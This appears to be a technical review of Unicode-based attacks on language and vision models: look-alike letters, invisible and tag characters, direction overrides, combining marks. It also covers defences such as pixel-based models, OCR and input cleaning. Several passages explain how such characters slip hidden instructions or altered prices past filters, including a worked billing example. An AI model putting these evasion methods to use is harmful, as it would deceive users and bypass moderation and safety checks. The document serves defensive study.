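Harmless files can trigger flags. Oxford Brookes University's *What are Turnitin flags in Feedback Studio?* (2020) describes a test in which Turnitin marked plainly visible text in a PDF of presentation slides as hidden. The University of Reading warns that unconventional formatting or a student's own fonts can cause flags.

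Turnitin says that a flag "is not necessarily an indicator of a problem". Some guidance for teachers is less cautious. UC San Diego Extended Studies, for example, shows a report with replaced characters and calls it "unacceptable behavior" that requires the instructor to approach the student.

That conclusion may be right for an essay full of replaced letters, but a flag alone is weak evidence. Suppose 10 of 1,000 students disguise their text and 30 others have a stray character or two in theirs. A scan that finds every case will flag 40 students, and three quarters of them will be innocent.

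The pattern of the characters helps separate the two groups. Hiding a long copied passage requires changes every few words, as the calculation above shows, while keyboard slips affect only an occasional word. Greek symbols in a formula stand alone instead of replacing letters inside English words. The number of invisible characters is a weaker clue, because a single quotation from a website can contain dozens. A teacher can check whether they occur only in the quotation, or ask the student for an earlier draft.

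Cleaning the text before scoring it protects these writers from accusations caused by stray characters, but not from a detector's ordinary mistakes. Creanga and Dinu's detector labelled 76.3% of unaltered human-written scientific abstracts as AI-generated at its default threshold. A threshold chosen for abstracts might have avoided most of these errors, since the detector almost always scored AI abstracts higher than human ones. At the one stricter setting they report, meant for all kinds of text, the detector flagged no human abstracts but caught only 1.2% of the AI texts.

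## Models that read characters by their shape

A model that read a picture of the text would avoid the mismatch that the attacks described so far exploit. If an altered string produces exactly the same picture as the original, the model receives the same input for both, so the alteration cannot change its answer.

This guarantee is strict, but it covers only the picture that the defender's own software draws. Fonts and displays differ, so two strings that look identical on a reader's phone may look different when the server draws them. If the server's two pictures differ even slightly, the guarantee no longer applies, and only experiments can show how the model will respond.

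### VIPER and its three sets of look-alikes

The 2019 paper *Text Processing Like Humans Do* compared people and models on text with changed letters. Its attack program, VIPER, replaces each character in a text with probability p, choosing from up to 20 look-alikes. It doesn't need to query the model it is attacking. At p = 0.1, a five-letter word has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of containing at least one replacement. At p = 0.4, the chance is 92%.

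The researchers made three sets of look-alikes from the first 30,000 Unicode characters.

| Set | How they chose the look-alikes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Image-based | Drew each character on a 24 by 24 grid and compared the pixels | Λ for A |
| Description-based | Picked characters whose Unicode names refer to the same letter in the same case | à for a |
| Simple | Chose one accented form for each English letter by hand | ĉ for c |

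The image-based and description-based sets share only four or five of the 20 look-alikes for an average character. A character's name can be a poor guide to its shape. For example, Cyrillic и is named as a "small letter i" but looks more like a mirrored N.

Readers would notice most of these replacements, so VIPER tests whether a text stays readable, not whether the changes are imperceptible. Six people tried to write out the original sentences. They got 75% of the sentences with simple accents exactly right, compared with 72.5% of the unaltered ones, so the accents made no clear difference. When VIPER replaced 80% of the characters, people still recovered at least 93% of them on average with every set.

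Language models did much worse. The table shows results with the description-based set.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Converting spelling to pronunciation | 40% worse with 10% of characters replaced |
| Labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on | More than 40% worse with 40% replaced |
| Grouping words into phrases | Worse still, with losses of up to 82% in the study |
| Detecting toxic comments | 30% worse only with 90% replaced |

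Toxicity detection appears more robust than it was because the researchers measured it with AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. A fall from a perfect 1 to 0.7 would cover 60% of the distance to guessing. Even replacing 10% of characters lowered the toxicity scores of about a quarter of toxic comments. In 55% of those cases, VIPER had altered a word from a list of only 20 offensive terms.

The simple accents harmed the models about as much as the description-based set did, although people found the accents much easier to read. The harm evidently did not depend on how different the letters looked.

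### What visual embeddings recovered

The researchers then tried three ways to protect the models. Adversarial training replaced 20% of the characters in the training text. Visual embeddings represented each character by the 576 pixel values of its picture instead of by numbers learned from text. Rule-based recovery replaced each unusual character with the ordinary letter or punctuation mark whose picture was closest.

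Visual embeddings helped considerably with pronunciation but slightly worsened word labelling and phrase grouping. They worked better when combined with adversarial training. With half the characters replaced, adversarial training alone improved word labelling by about 12 percentage points, while the two together improved it by about 20. The model apparently needed training on altered text before it could make good use of the visual embeddings.

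Rule-based recovery almost completely undid the simple accents. Against the more varied description-based set, the combined method did better on every task except toxicity detection. But even with it, phrase grouping stayed below 60% of its normal score when 90% of characters were replaced.

Part of the problem was that comparing pictures of characters pixel by pixel gives a normal s and a small raised ˢ a low similarity, because they cover different parts of the grid. A network that learns to recognise shapes at different sizes might avoid this error.

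### Passing text through OCR

"Bad Characters: Imperceptible NLP Attacks" (2021), which demonstrated attacks on translation and moderation services, also proposed a defence that works with an existing model. A program draws the incoming text as an image, an OCR program reads the image, and the existing model receives the recognised text.

They tested this on the altered sentences they had already made for the Fairseq translation model, 500 for each kind of perturbation. They rendered the sentences in GNU Unifont and read them with Tesseract, a free OCR program that they had tuned to that font. The defence stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reordering or deletions, and most that used homoglyphs. It also lowered the BLEU score on unaltered sentences by 6.2%, because Tesseract sometimes misread ordinary text.

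OCR contributed little to the perfect result for deletions, because the researchers' code carried out the backspaces before drawing each sentence. A simple filter can remove most invisible characters without OCR. OCR helped most against homoglyphs, though they were the only kind of attack it did not fully stop.

The test conditions were favourable too, since Tesseract had to read only one font, with no smudges or tilted pages. But a better OCR program could reduce the loss of accuracy. A service could also limit the loss by using OCR only for messages that contain non-ASCII characters or control codes, so most English messages would go straight to the model.

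The OCR program can itself be compromised. *Invisible Threats* (2023) describes a tampered OCR model that adds invisible characters to its output when an image contains certain patches. A person checking the output would see nothing wrong, but the next program would receive altered text. The attack is harder to use against this defence because the defender draws the image, so an outsider can't simply paste a patch onto it. Removing invisible characters from the OCR output would block the attack.

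### Translating from pictures of sentences

A model can also work from the image directly. Salesky, Etter and Post (2021), in *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations*, built translation models that never convert the source text into tokens:

1. A program draws the sentence as one long greyscale image.
2. It cuts the image into overlapping vertical slices, typically moving 10 pixels along for each one.
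3. A small image network turns each slice into an embedding.
4. An ordinary translation model processes the embeddings and writes the translation in subword tokens.

The last step means that only the input is visual. Readers still get normal text in the target language.

The visual models trained on about 200,000 TED talk sentences per language pair scored close to well-tuned subword models. They scored between 0.4 and 1.3 BLEU points lower for six source languages and 1.5 points higher for German. With millions of training sentences, the visual model scored one point lower for German and about one point higher for Chinese.

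Altered text produced much larger differences.

| Source text | Subword model | Visual model |
|---|---|---|
| Russian with Latin look-alikes | Falls towards 0 BLEU | Hardly changes |
| Arabic with added vowel marks | Loses up to 31 points | Loses at most 4 points |
| German with rearranged letters | Falls to 1.9 BLEU | Scores 25.9 BLEU |

The visual model's score on Russian hardly changed even when the researchers replaced every letter that had a Latin look-alike. One Russian sentence meant "I'm going to tell you about that technology." After the substitutions, the subword model translated it as "I'm going to put my mouth in the dam of ecsta chhallogi." The visual model's translation differed from the correct meaning only in using "this" instead of "that".

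The gain was much smaller on text with accidental look-alikes. Russian patent abstracts contain some Latin letters left by OCR errors and some legitimate ones, as in chemical formulas. On these abstracts, the visual model scored 10.5 BLEU and the subword model 9.9. All the models were trained on talks and translated patents poorly, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

Salesky and colleagues did not test invisible characters or direction controls. A visual model should withstand both if the software that draws the text follows Unicode's display rules. If the software drew a box for each control character instead, those boxes would appear in the model's input.

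The main drawback was longer training. Taking a slice every 10 pixels produced about twice as many slices as a subword model has tokens, and training took twice as long. With a slice every 20 pixels, training took only 20% longer, but the translations were usually worse. Drawing the text took negligible time.

### PIXEL and language models without a vocabulary

In *Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022), Rust, Lotz and colleagues applied the idea to a general-purpose language model, PIXEL. They drew text on a strip 16 pixels high and 8,464 pixels wide, then cut it into 529 square patches. During training, they hid a quarter of the patches and had the model reconstruct the missing pixels. They usually hid several neighbouring patches at once, so the model had to predict whole words from context instead of completing half-visible letters.

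After this training, they replaced the part that reconstructs pixels with a small classifier for each task. They compared the result with BERT, which had learned from nearly the same English text.

| Test | BERT | PIXEL |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling words, ordinary English | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| Labelling words, with look-alike characters | 38% | Above 92% |
| Average over a set of English comprehension tasks | 80.0 | 74.1 |
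| Answering questions about a passage | 88.2 | 81.4 |

The second row shows the lowest scores in the tests with look-alike characters. BERT failed even though the researchers had included altered text when they trained both models for this task.

PIXEL's advantage was less clear when the models had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, a task that depends more on meaning. Both models did worse on altered text, though PIXEL's performance generally fell less. PIXEL also did worse than BERT at understanding unaltered English, which matters more to most users than resistance to an attack they may never face. It has fewer parameters than BERT (86 million against 110 million), and the researchers thought longer training might narrow the gap.

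Training PIXEL took eight days on eight data-centre graphics processors. Its main layers run as fast as BERT's at the same input length. Its handling of other scripts was the stronger reason to accept its lower scores in English. On Coptic, which BERT's vocabulary hardly covers, PIXEL labelled 96.0% of words correctly and BERT 26.5%.

### Small marks that mislead visual models

Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, who had proposed the OCR defence, published an attack on it in *When Vision Fails* (2023). The attack adds combining marks, such as accents, to the text. Unlike an invisible character, a combining mark changes how the text looks, so rendering the text as an image doesn't remove it.

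An attacker who controls only the text can choose which marks to add and where, but can't change individual pixels. The researchers chose the marks and their positions with the same kind of evolutionary search as in 2021, and generated 500 examples for each budget of up to five marks. They ran all the attacks on their own copies of the models.

| System | Measure | Unaltered | With five marks |
|---|---|---|---|
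| OCR followed by translation | chrF | 60.9 | 24.2 |
| OCR followed by toxicity detection | Correct labels | 87.6% | 31.8% |
| Visual translation model | chrF | 57.9 | 24.5 |
| CANINE, answering questions | F1 | 67.6 | 5.0 |

The chrF measure scores a translation by the short character sequences it shares with a human translation. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. CANINE reads code points, so its result isn't evidence about models that read shapes. The visual translation model was a version of the one by Salesky and colleagues.

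Two marks were enough to push the toxicity system below 50%. Microsoft's TrOCR, the OCR program in these tests, did more than overlook the marks. With five marks, its output differed from the input by about 12 single-character edits on average, and ignoring the marks would account for only five of those.

In the earlier Arabic test, the visual model lost at most four BLEU points. The marks in that test were ordinary vowel signs in their proper places, while the 2023 search looked for the most damaging marks it could find. The languages and scoring methods also differed, so the results don't necessarily conflict. A model can cope well with natural variation and still fail when someone chooses the variation to mislead it.

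The researchers also asked 200 people to read the altered text and kept 194 responses. Between 93.3% and 97.9% of participants retyped the example sentences correctly. Participants also judged whether 12 sentences were toxic or harmless, and between 80.4% and 99.5% answered correctly for each sentence. The lowest score was for "this band sucks anyways", where some participants may have disagreed about what counts as toxic rather than misread the words.

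The study shows that people could read the marked text, but it does not show that they overlooked the marks, because the instructions drew attention to them by asking participants to retype the sentences without them. A moderator who saw accents scattered over an English insult would probably suspect a trick. The attack remains useful where no person looks at the text, or where readers can see the marks but cannot act on them.

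It can also survive printing, because a printed accent is still there when someone scans the page, whereas a Cyrillic а becomes an ordinary-looking letter on paper. Boucher and colleagues suggest that a company could add marks to documents it must hand over in a lawsuit, so that the other side's software misreads the text and searches miss important pages.

Their main remedy is to delete combining marks before drawing the text. They say this fully prevents the attack, which is too strong, because their rule covers one block of 112 code points, although they count 256 combining marks in Unicode. The rule also leaves in place accented letters encoded as single characters, such as ã. An attacker could try these letters and the remaining marks, if the font includes them. Deleting marks can also change the meaning in languages that need them, so for those languages they recommend training the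 model on marked text.

Someone who supplies an image instead of text can make subtler changes. Song (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, showed that tiny changes to an image could alter the recognised words and the output of language software that used those words. Such changes threaten systems that read scans and screenshots, but they do not apply directly to the OCR defence, because there the attacker never handles the image.

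### Reading text as images in 2025 and 2026

Recent interest in image input comes largely from its potential to reduce computation. *See the Text* (2025) rendered text as images and gave them to an existing model that could process pictures. On three language tasks, the model did about as well as it did with ordinary text tokens, while using 4.43 times fewer tokens and 70.5% less computation. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) describes a model that can recover more than ten text tokens from each image token. Visual models took more computation to train than subword models in 2021, but image input may now be more efficient for some uses.

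*VISTA-Bench* (2026) tested 18 models on the same questions as typed text and as pictures of text. On questions with no other image, the models were on average 15.2 percentage points less accurate when the text was a picture. A company that switched every message to image input would probably lose more from misread ordinary text than it gained in protection, unless attacks were very common.

Another concern is that a model reading compressed images may guess words from context instead of recognising their letters. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-OCR text scrambled until it no longer made sense. The model's performance fell from about 90% to 20%, which suggests that it had been guessing many words. Such guessing could repair an altered letter in a familiar word, but context offers little help with an account number or an unusual name.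 Traditional OCR programs rely less on context and performed much better on the scrambled text, so they would be a safer choice for the OCR defence.

Models that both read and write pixels are at an earlier stage. Hu, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *MIXAR*, trained one with up to 477 million parameters, small for a language model, on eight languages. It writes its answers as images, so the researchers needed a much larger model to read them for scoring.

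They replaced letters in the prompts with look-alikes and compared MIXAR with two small models that use tokenizers. With 10% of letters replaced, MIXAR kept 54% to 83% of its normal accuracy, while the other models kept 26% to 56%. With 20% replaced, the largest MIXAR model answered 11.4% of questions correctly on one test, compared with 8.0% and 4.2% for the others. None of these scores is useful in practice. Always giving the most common answer would score 18.8% on translated versions of the same test.

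MIXAR's robustness also depended on the font. The researchers used only look-alikes that closely matched the originals in MIXAR's own fonts. Its accuracy fell sharply when the look-alikes, or the whole text, appeared in fonts that were not in its training data. Rust and colleagues had already found that PIXEL performed poorly on new fonts too. A defender can always draw text in a familiar font, but an attacker can still introduce unfamiliar shapes by choosing characters which that font lacks, so that the software has to draw them in another.

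Larger models that read images also struggle with visible changes. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) found that leading models read clean text almost perfectly but failed on altered characters that people could still read. *When MLLMs miss what humans read* (2026) examines another case, which it calls "squint text". *ArmorOCR* (2026) reports that training consistently improves performance on manipulated text without reducing general OCR ability.

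Attacks that change the image itself have had mixed results on the newest systems. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) made slight changes to page images and adjusted them using only the text that DeepSeek-OCR returned. Some of the transcriptions were cut short or full of repetition. But none of the nine pages in the formal test met the target for success, and the researchers could not make the model produce text of their choice. The target was very demanding. The output's similarity to the normal transcription had to be at most 0.05, where 1 means identical, so an attack could fail the test and still change a price or remove a paragraph.

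## Cleaning the input and why it falls short

In 2021, Boucher and colleagues concluded that language systems need "careful input sanitization, just like conventional applications". A few lines of code can delete every zero-width space, so it is tempting to think that cleaning the input settles the matter. That conclusion rests on four assumptions:

1. Developers can list the harmful characters.
2. Removing those characters does no harm to honest text.
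3. Every program that handles the text works from the same cleaned version.
4. The cleaned text matches what the person read on the screen.

All four can hold for a username. For ordinary messages in many languages, none of them holds completely.

### Listing the harmful characters

Deletion controls are easy to list, and Boucher suspects that few language models need to accept them. Most invisible characters also belong to known classes.

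Look-alikes are harder to list, partly because Unicode keeps growing. Version 18.0 added 13,007 characters in September 2026. According to the Unicode Consortium's *ICU 79 Released* (2026), ICU, a library that many programs use to handle text, added support for them about six weeks later. But 11,328 of the new characters belong to an ancient Chinese script and are unlikely to pass for Latin letters. The older characters are a bigger problem, since paultendo found 793 likely look-alike pairs that Unicode's table lacked. Someone also has to decide how closely a character must resemble another to go on the list.

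*Antares-Smaug* (2026) measured how much a filter's effectiveness depends on whether its writer knows the attack. It studied text that tries to sway a model's choice between named options, and compared a sanitizer frozen before the new attacks with one written with knowledge of them. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Attack text | No sanitizer | Frozen sanitizer | Informed sanitizer |
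|---|---|---|---|
| From the building stage | 22.9% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| New sentences | 36.8% | 27.0% | 15.5% |
| New Unicode tricks | 34.9% | 23.7% | 1.5% |

The frozen sanitizer stopped about a third of the Unicode attacks that had worked, while the informed one stopped 96%. Results on a second model were similar. Another defence, which renamed the options to A, B and C so that names in the text would not match any option, made the Unicode attacks slightly more successful.

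A test of input cleaning can overstate how well it works if the filter's author knew in advance which tricks the attack would use, because a real attacker can look for characters that the filter omits.

Developers can avoid some of this by listing the characters they accept instead of the ones they reject. A form that takes only English text can accept ordinary letters, digits and punctuation and reject everything else, including characters that Unicode hasn't yet added. A translation service can't be this restrictive. Listing accepted characters also doesn't stop look-alikes within the accepted set, such as the capital I in "paypaI". Boucher considers replacing unfamiliar words with similar ones from a dictionary, but warns that this could give attackers another way to attack.

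### What filtering does to honest text

A simple filter deletes invisible characters that some languages need. For example, the Unicode Consortium notes that the Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without its zero-width non-joiner. Persian and Sinhala words, combined emojis and mixed Hebrew and English text also rely on invisible characters.

A filter can keep joiners and non-joiners only where they are likely to matter. For identifiers, the Consortium describes three such places:

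- a non-joiner between two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian
- a non-joiner between consonants after a virama, the sign that removes a consonant's built-in vowel in many Indian scripts
- a joiner after a virama, as in the Sinhala spelling of Sri Lanka

These rules would remove a joiner from the English word "funding" and leave Persian words intact. They still let some invisible changes through. For example, Tamil needs one of these characters in only one case, but the rules allow them in many other Tamil sequences where they make no visible difference. A filter for general text would also need separate rules for emojis.

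Graves suggests looking for the patterns that hidden messages produce. In one of the encodings he tested, each character of the message becomes eight zero-width characters, so the 12-character instruction "Reply VIOLET" needs 96 in a row. Legitimate text doesn't need such a run. But this check would miss a single zero-width character that splits a word, so a filter also needs the rules about position.

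Stricter cleaning suits a narrower range of text. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text that cleans its input in this order:

1. It replaces look-alikes from a chosen table.
2. It converts curly quotation marks, dashes and fractions to ASCII.
3. It splits accented letters, deletes the accents and recombines what is left.
4. It deletes every format character, including joiners and direction controls.
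5. It reduces repeated spaces to one.

For an English classifier, the loss may be small. In French, the third step removes the difference between "pêche" (fishing or peach) and "péché" (sin). In Russian, it turns й into и, a different letter.

### Programs that see different versions

A filter can miss a forbidden word if it runs before Unicode normalization. Suppose it searches for "scam", and someone writes the c as ⅽ, the small Roman numeral for 100. The filter finds no match, but if the next program applies NFKC normalization, the numeral becomes an ordinary c and the text then contains "scam".

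Deleting characters can also create new ones. Java stores text in UTF-16, an encoding that represents each tag character as two halves. If H and L are the halves of a tag character, the sequence H H L L contains one complete character in the middle. A filter that deletes it leaves H L, which is another tag character. AWS therefore advises Java programmers to repeat the cleaning until the text stops changing, and to delete stray halves too.

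Its sample code for doing this also has a bug that deletes valid characters. The code identifies stray halves by checking only the last four hexadecimal digits of each code point. U+1D800, for example, is a character in Sutton SignWriting, a script for writing sign languages. The code deletes it because its last four digits, D800, match the value of a stray half. The same bug deletes much of that script and some rare Chinese characters.

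The order of the steps matters even when each works as intended. As paultendo points out, a program that applies the confusables table without NFKC can turn "account10", written with mathematical digits, into "accountlo". Applying NFKC first gives ordinary digits. The table and NFKC give different results for 16 styled forms of capital I, seven of zero and seven of one, and for the long s.

Programs also normalize text differently. According to paultendo, in *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, Chromium uses NFD, the programming language Rust uses NFC, and the web framework Django does not normalize at all when checking for confusables. If people type the é in a name in two different ways, one program could therefore treat the results as the same name and another could treat them as two names.

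Even a correct filter gives no protection if the main model doesn't receive the filtered text. An application might send a cleaned message to a safety checker and, once it is approved, pass the original to the main model, including the hidden instruction that was removed from the checker's copy.

*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the normalized version and raising an alert if invisible characters have disappeared. It also recommends logging every character that a program drops or replaces, and testing whether the safety checker and the main model handle Unicode the same way. A company can then see what an attacker sent even though the model received only the cleaned version.

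### One message through four cleaning steps

In this example, an attacker wants a billing program to charge 91 per square metre while the person who approves the message sees 19. Capitals stand for Hebrew letters, ⟨ZWSP⟩ for a zero-width space and ⟨RLO⟩ for a right-to-left override.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Stored | `bⅰll DANA fоr 11 m² a⟨ZWSP⟩t ⟨RLO⟩91` |
| Displayed | `bill ANAD for 11 m² at 19` |

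The i in "bill" is a small Roman numeral, and the o in "for" is Cyrillic. The Hebrew name displays from right to left, as it should. The next table shows what happens when a program applies four cleaning steps in a poor order.

| Step | Text afterwards | Repaired | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply NFKC | `bill DANA fоr 11 m2 a⟨ZWSP⟩t ⟨RLO⟩91` | "bill" | m² becomes m2 |
| Delete invisible characters | `bill DANA fоr 11 m2 at 91` | "at" | The price the person read is lost |
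| Apply Unicode's full confusables table | `bill DANA for ll rn2 at 9l` | "for" | The digit 1 becomes l, and m becomes rn |
| Store the text in display order | `bill ANAD for ll rn2 at 9l` | Nothing | The Hebrew name is now backwards |

Deleting the override causes the most serious error. The text then looks clean and displays the same way everywhere, but it contains the attacker's price. The last step can't recover the 19 because the control that produced it is gone.

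Boucher recommends working out the display order and storing the text in that order. This must happen before the program deletes the reordering controls or applies the confusables table, because changing a character can change its direction. For example, the number 11 after a Hebrew name appears to the left of the name, but if the table has turned it into "ll", it appears on the right because those are Latin letters.

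The program can reorder only the Latin letters and digits that an override has reversed. It should not store all text in display order, since that reverses ordinary Hebrew. For this message, it would first reorder the reversed characters, then delete the override and the zero-width space. It would convert the Roman numeral but leave the superscript, and replace look-alikes only in words that mix scripts. The result would be `bill DANA for 11 m² at 19`, which is what the person read.

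Those exceptions work because they fit this message. A word written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes would pass through unchanged. Text with more complex direction controls can also display differently in left-to-right and right-to-left paragraphs, so a program can't reliably determine what the reader sees without information about the reader's layout.

Boucher also suggests changing the display instead. If a translation website removes direction controls from its input box, the user sees 91, the same number the model will process. This doesn't help if the user already approved the message in an email program that displayed 19.

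### Removing, rejecting, warning and retraining

The measured results come from different tasks, so they show what each method costs but don't rank the methods.

| Measure | Protection | False alarms or damage |
|---|---|---|
| Replace look-alikes using a short table | Detection of AI text returned to 86–104% of its normal rate | Changed 3% of clean documents; no extra false accusations |
| Replace look-alikes using Unicode's full table | Removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, but detection did not recover | Changed 15% of clean documents; more false accusations from four of nine detectors |
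| Warn about unclosed direction controls in source code | Can reveal many Trojan Source attacks, but misses marks that need no closing | Fewer than one code change in 134,000 matched, but 98.8% of matches were false alarms |
| Retrain a spam detector on altered messages | Raised detection of spam with homoglyphs from 41.3% to 99.5% | Raised the share of legitimate messages flagged from 0.30% to 0.82% |

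The first two rows come from *Attacking Only Half the Data*. The short table removed only 61.8% of the substituted characters, yet it worked better than the full one. This is likely because the full table is meant for comparing names and often supplies the wrong letter for reading. For example, it maps characters that resemble a capital I to l, so a disguised "It" becomes "lt" and the detector still has to judge a misspelled word. Neither table can undo changes other than character substitutions. In a second collection, where the attack also swapped words, cleaning with the short table restored detection to only 16–91% of normal.

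Rejecting a whole message avoids guessing what the writer meant. Rejecting only a single word is dangerous, as Boucher notes, because it lets an attacker delete words. If a program drops every word that mixes scripts, an attacker can replace the "o" in "not" with a Cyrillic "о" so that the model receives "do pay" instead of "do not pay". Boucher therefore prefers to stop and raise an alarm. That works when the sender is present and can retype the word, but it could delay a legitimate email from someone who used the wrong keyboard layout.

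A warning leaves the text unchanged and lets a person decide what to do. Programmers reviewing code can act on a warning because the tool can point to the exact line. Warnings would be less useful to people reading hundreds of messages a day, especially if most of the warnings were false.

Retraining leaves the text as it is and teaches the model to handle alterations. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* tested whether this works for attacks missing from the training data. The researchers trained one version of BERT on ordinary messages plus spam altered in only two ways, by adding visible letters or invisible characters. It caught 79.7% of spam with homoglyphs, compared with 99.5% for the version in the table, which was trained on every kind of alteration. On other visible changes, such as swapped letters, it trailed that version by at most 2.3 percentage points. Like a list of characters,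 retraining is therefore weaker against some attacks it didn't include, though it carried over to new attacks better than the frozen sanitizer did.

The 99.5% figure may be too high. The paper says in one place that the altered training messages came from the training set, and in another that they came from the test set. If they came from the test set, the model might have seen some of its test messages during training. The 79.7% figure is more reliable, because the researchers state that none of that version's altered examples came from the test messages.

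The rise in false alarms also matters more than it appears to. If 5% of messages are spam, about 5% of flagged messages are legitimate before retraining and about 14% are afterward.

Cleaning can even undo the benefit of retraining. An earlier version of the detector in *DeBERTa-ConPara* cleaned both its training examples and the texts it later judged. Cleaning the examples removed the alterations the model was supposed to learn from. The revised version trains on raw text and cleans only new input.

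Adding invisible characters to a model's vocabulary is a weaker remedy. The model no longer receives an unknown token, but Boucher points out that the text still differs from most of the model's training data. The change also doesn't help with reordered text, because the letters remain in the wrong order.

### How vendors have responded

In 2021, Boucher and colleagues wrote to contacts at the companies whose language systems they had successfully attacked, suggesting either cleaning the input with fixed rules or reading it with OCR. They didn't use the companies' bug bounty programmes because flaws in machine-learning systems didn't seem to qualify at the time. More than two years later, only Google Translate appeared to have improved, and direction controls still caused errors in its translations.

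That gap is consistent with the difficulty of the repair. A service can delete or replace many characters one at a time, but to handle direction controls it has to work out what the reader saw. This difficulty doesn't explain why the other companies didn't fix even the simple cases.

Later researchers also had trouble getting an answer. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* reports that the developers of the apps and spam services did not reply after being told about the problem six months before publication.

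By 2026, the best-documented filters dealt mainly with tag characters. AWS offers code to delete them and a rule to block them, but customers must add either one themselves. AWS advises testing the rule for false alarms but doesn't publish a false-alarm rate.

Outside tests suggest that protection can depend on how someone reaches a model. In the tests described earlier, the Claude app appeared to remove tag characters, but Claude models could still decode them when Graves used the programming interface. Newer models have since replaced those he tested. Developers who build on such an interface should still test it directly, because it may not have the same filter as the company's chat app.

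In version 18.0 of its standard, the Unicode Consortium recommends that software make variation selectors visible, rather than delete them, when they are used in ways the standard doesn't allow. It cites attacks on AI applications as one reason. This helps a person who inspects the text, but a model that receives it automatically still needs a filter.

### Names, messages and archives

For usernames and other identifiers, it is best to reject input that contains disallowed characters. A person can pick another name, and limiting the characters in names doesn't stop anyone from writing ordinary prose. Silently replacing letters is worse because it may give users a name they didn't type. The site should also compare skeletons to catch names that imitate existing ones. Since Unicode 15.0, the Consortium's standard profile for identifiers has excluded joiners and non-joiners, but a site with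 Persian or Sinhala users can allow them where those languages need them.

Email addresses show how the rules can differ within one line. In `"Joey" <joe31834@gmail.com>`, the part before the @ identifies an account, so the Consortium recommends strictly limiting its scripts and excluding direction controls. The name in quotation marks can mix scripts and include emojis, but it can't contain embeddings, overrides, isolates or more than four combining marks in a row. Even with these limits, the Consortium suggests that email programs isolate the parts of the address so that text in one can't reorder another.

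For messages and other free text, a service should keep the original and give its models a separate cleaned version. Cleaning should resolve overrides first, keep joiners where the script or emoji needs them, and replace look-alikes only in words that mix scripts. If the text can trigger a payment or a file deletion, the service should hold it for review whenever cleaning changes a number or reveals hidden text. Retraining is also useful for classifiers that face daily attacks, provided someone checks the false alarms.

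Archives should never replace the original with a cleaned copy, because unusual characters may be evidence of an attack or of who wrote a document. *Occluded Oculus* (2026), a study of disguised writing style, warns that cleaning can weaken authorship analysis and recommends combining some normalization with selective preservation. But raw text can mislead software. *Data interference* (2025) raises this problem for linguists, who have paid little attention to how homoglyphs affect their text collections.

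An archive can serve both needs by storing the original bytes and building its search index from a cleaned copy. It can then rebuild the index from the original when Unicode's tables improve. If it cleaned its only copy, it couldn't recover the deleted characters.
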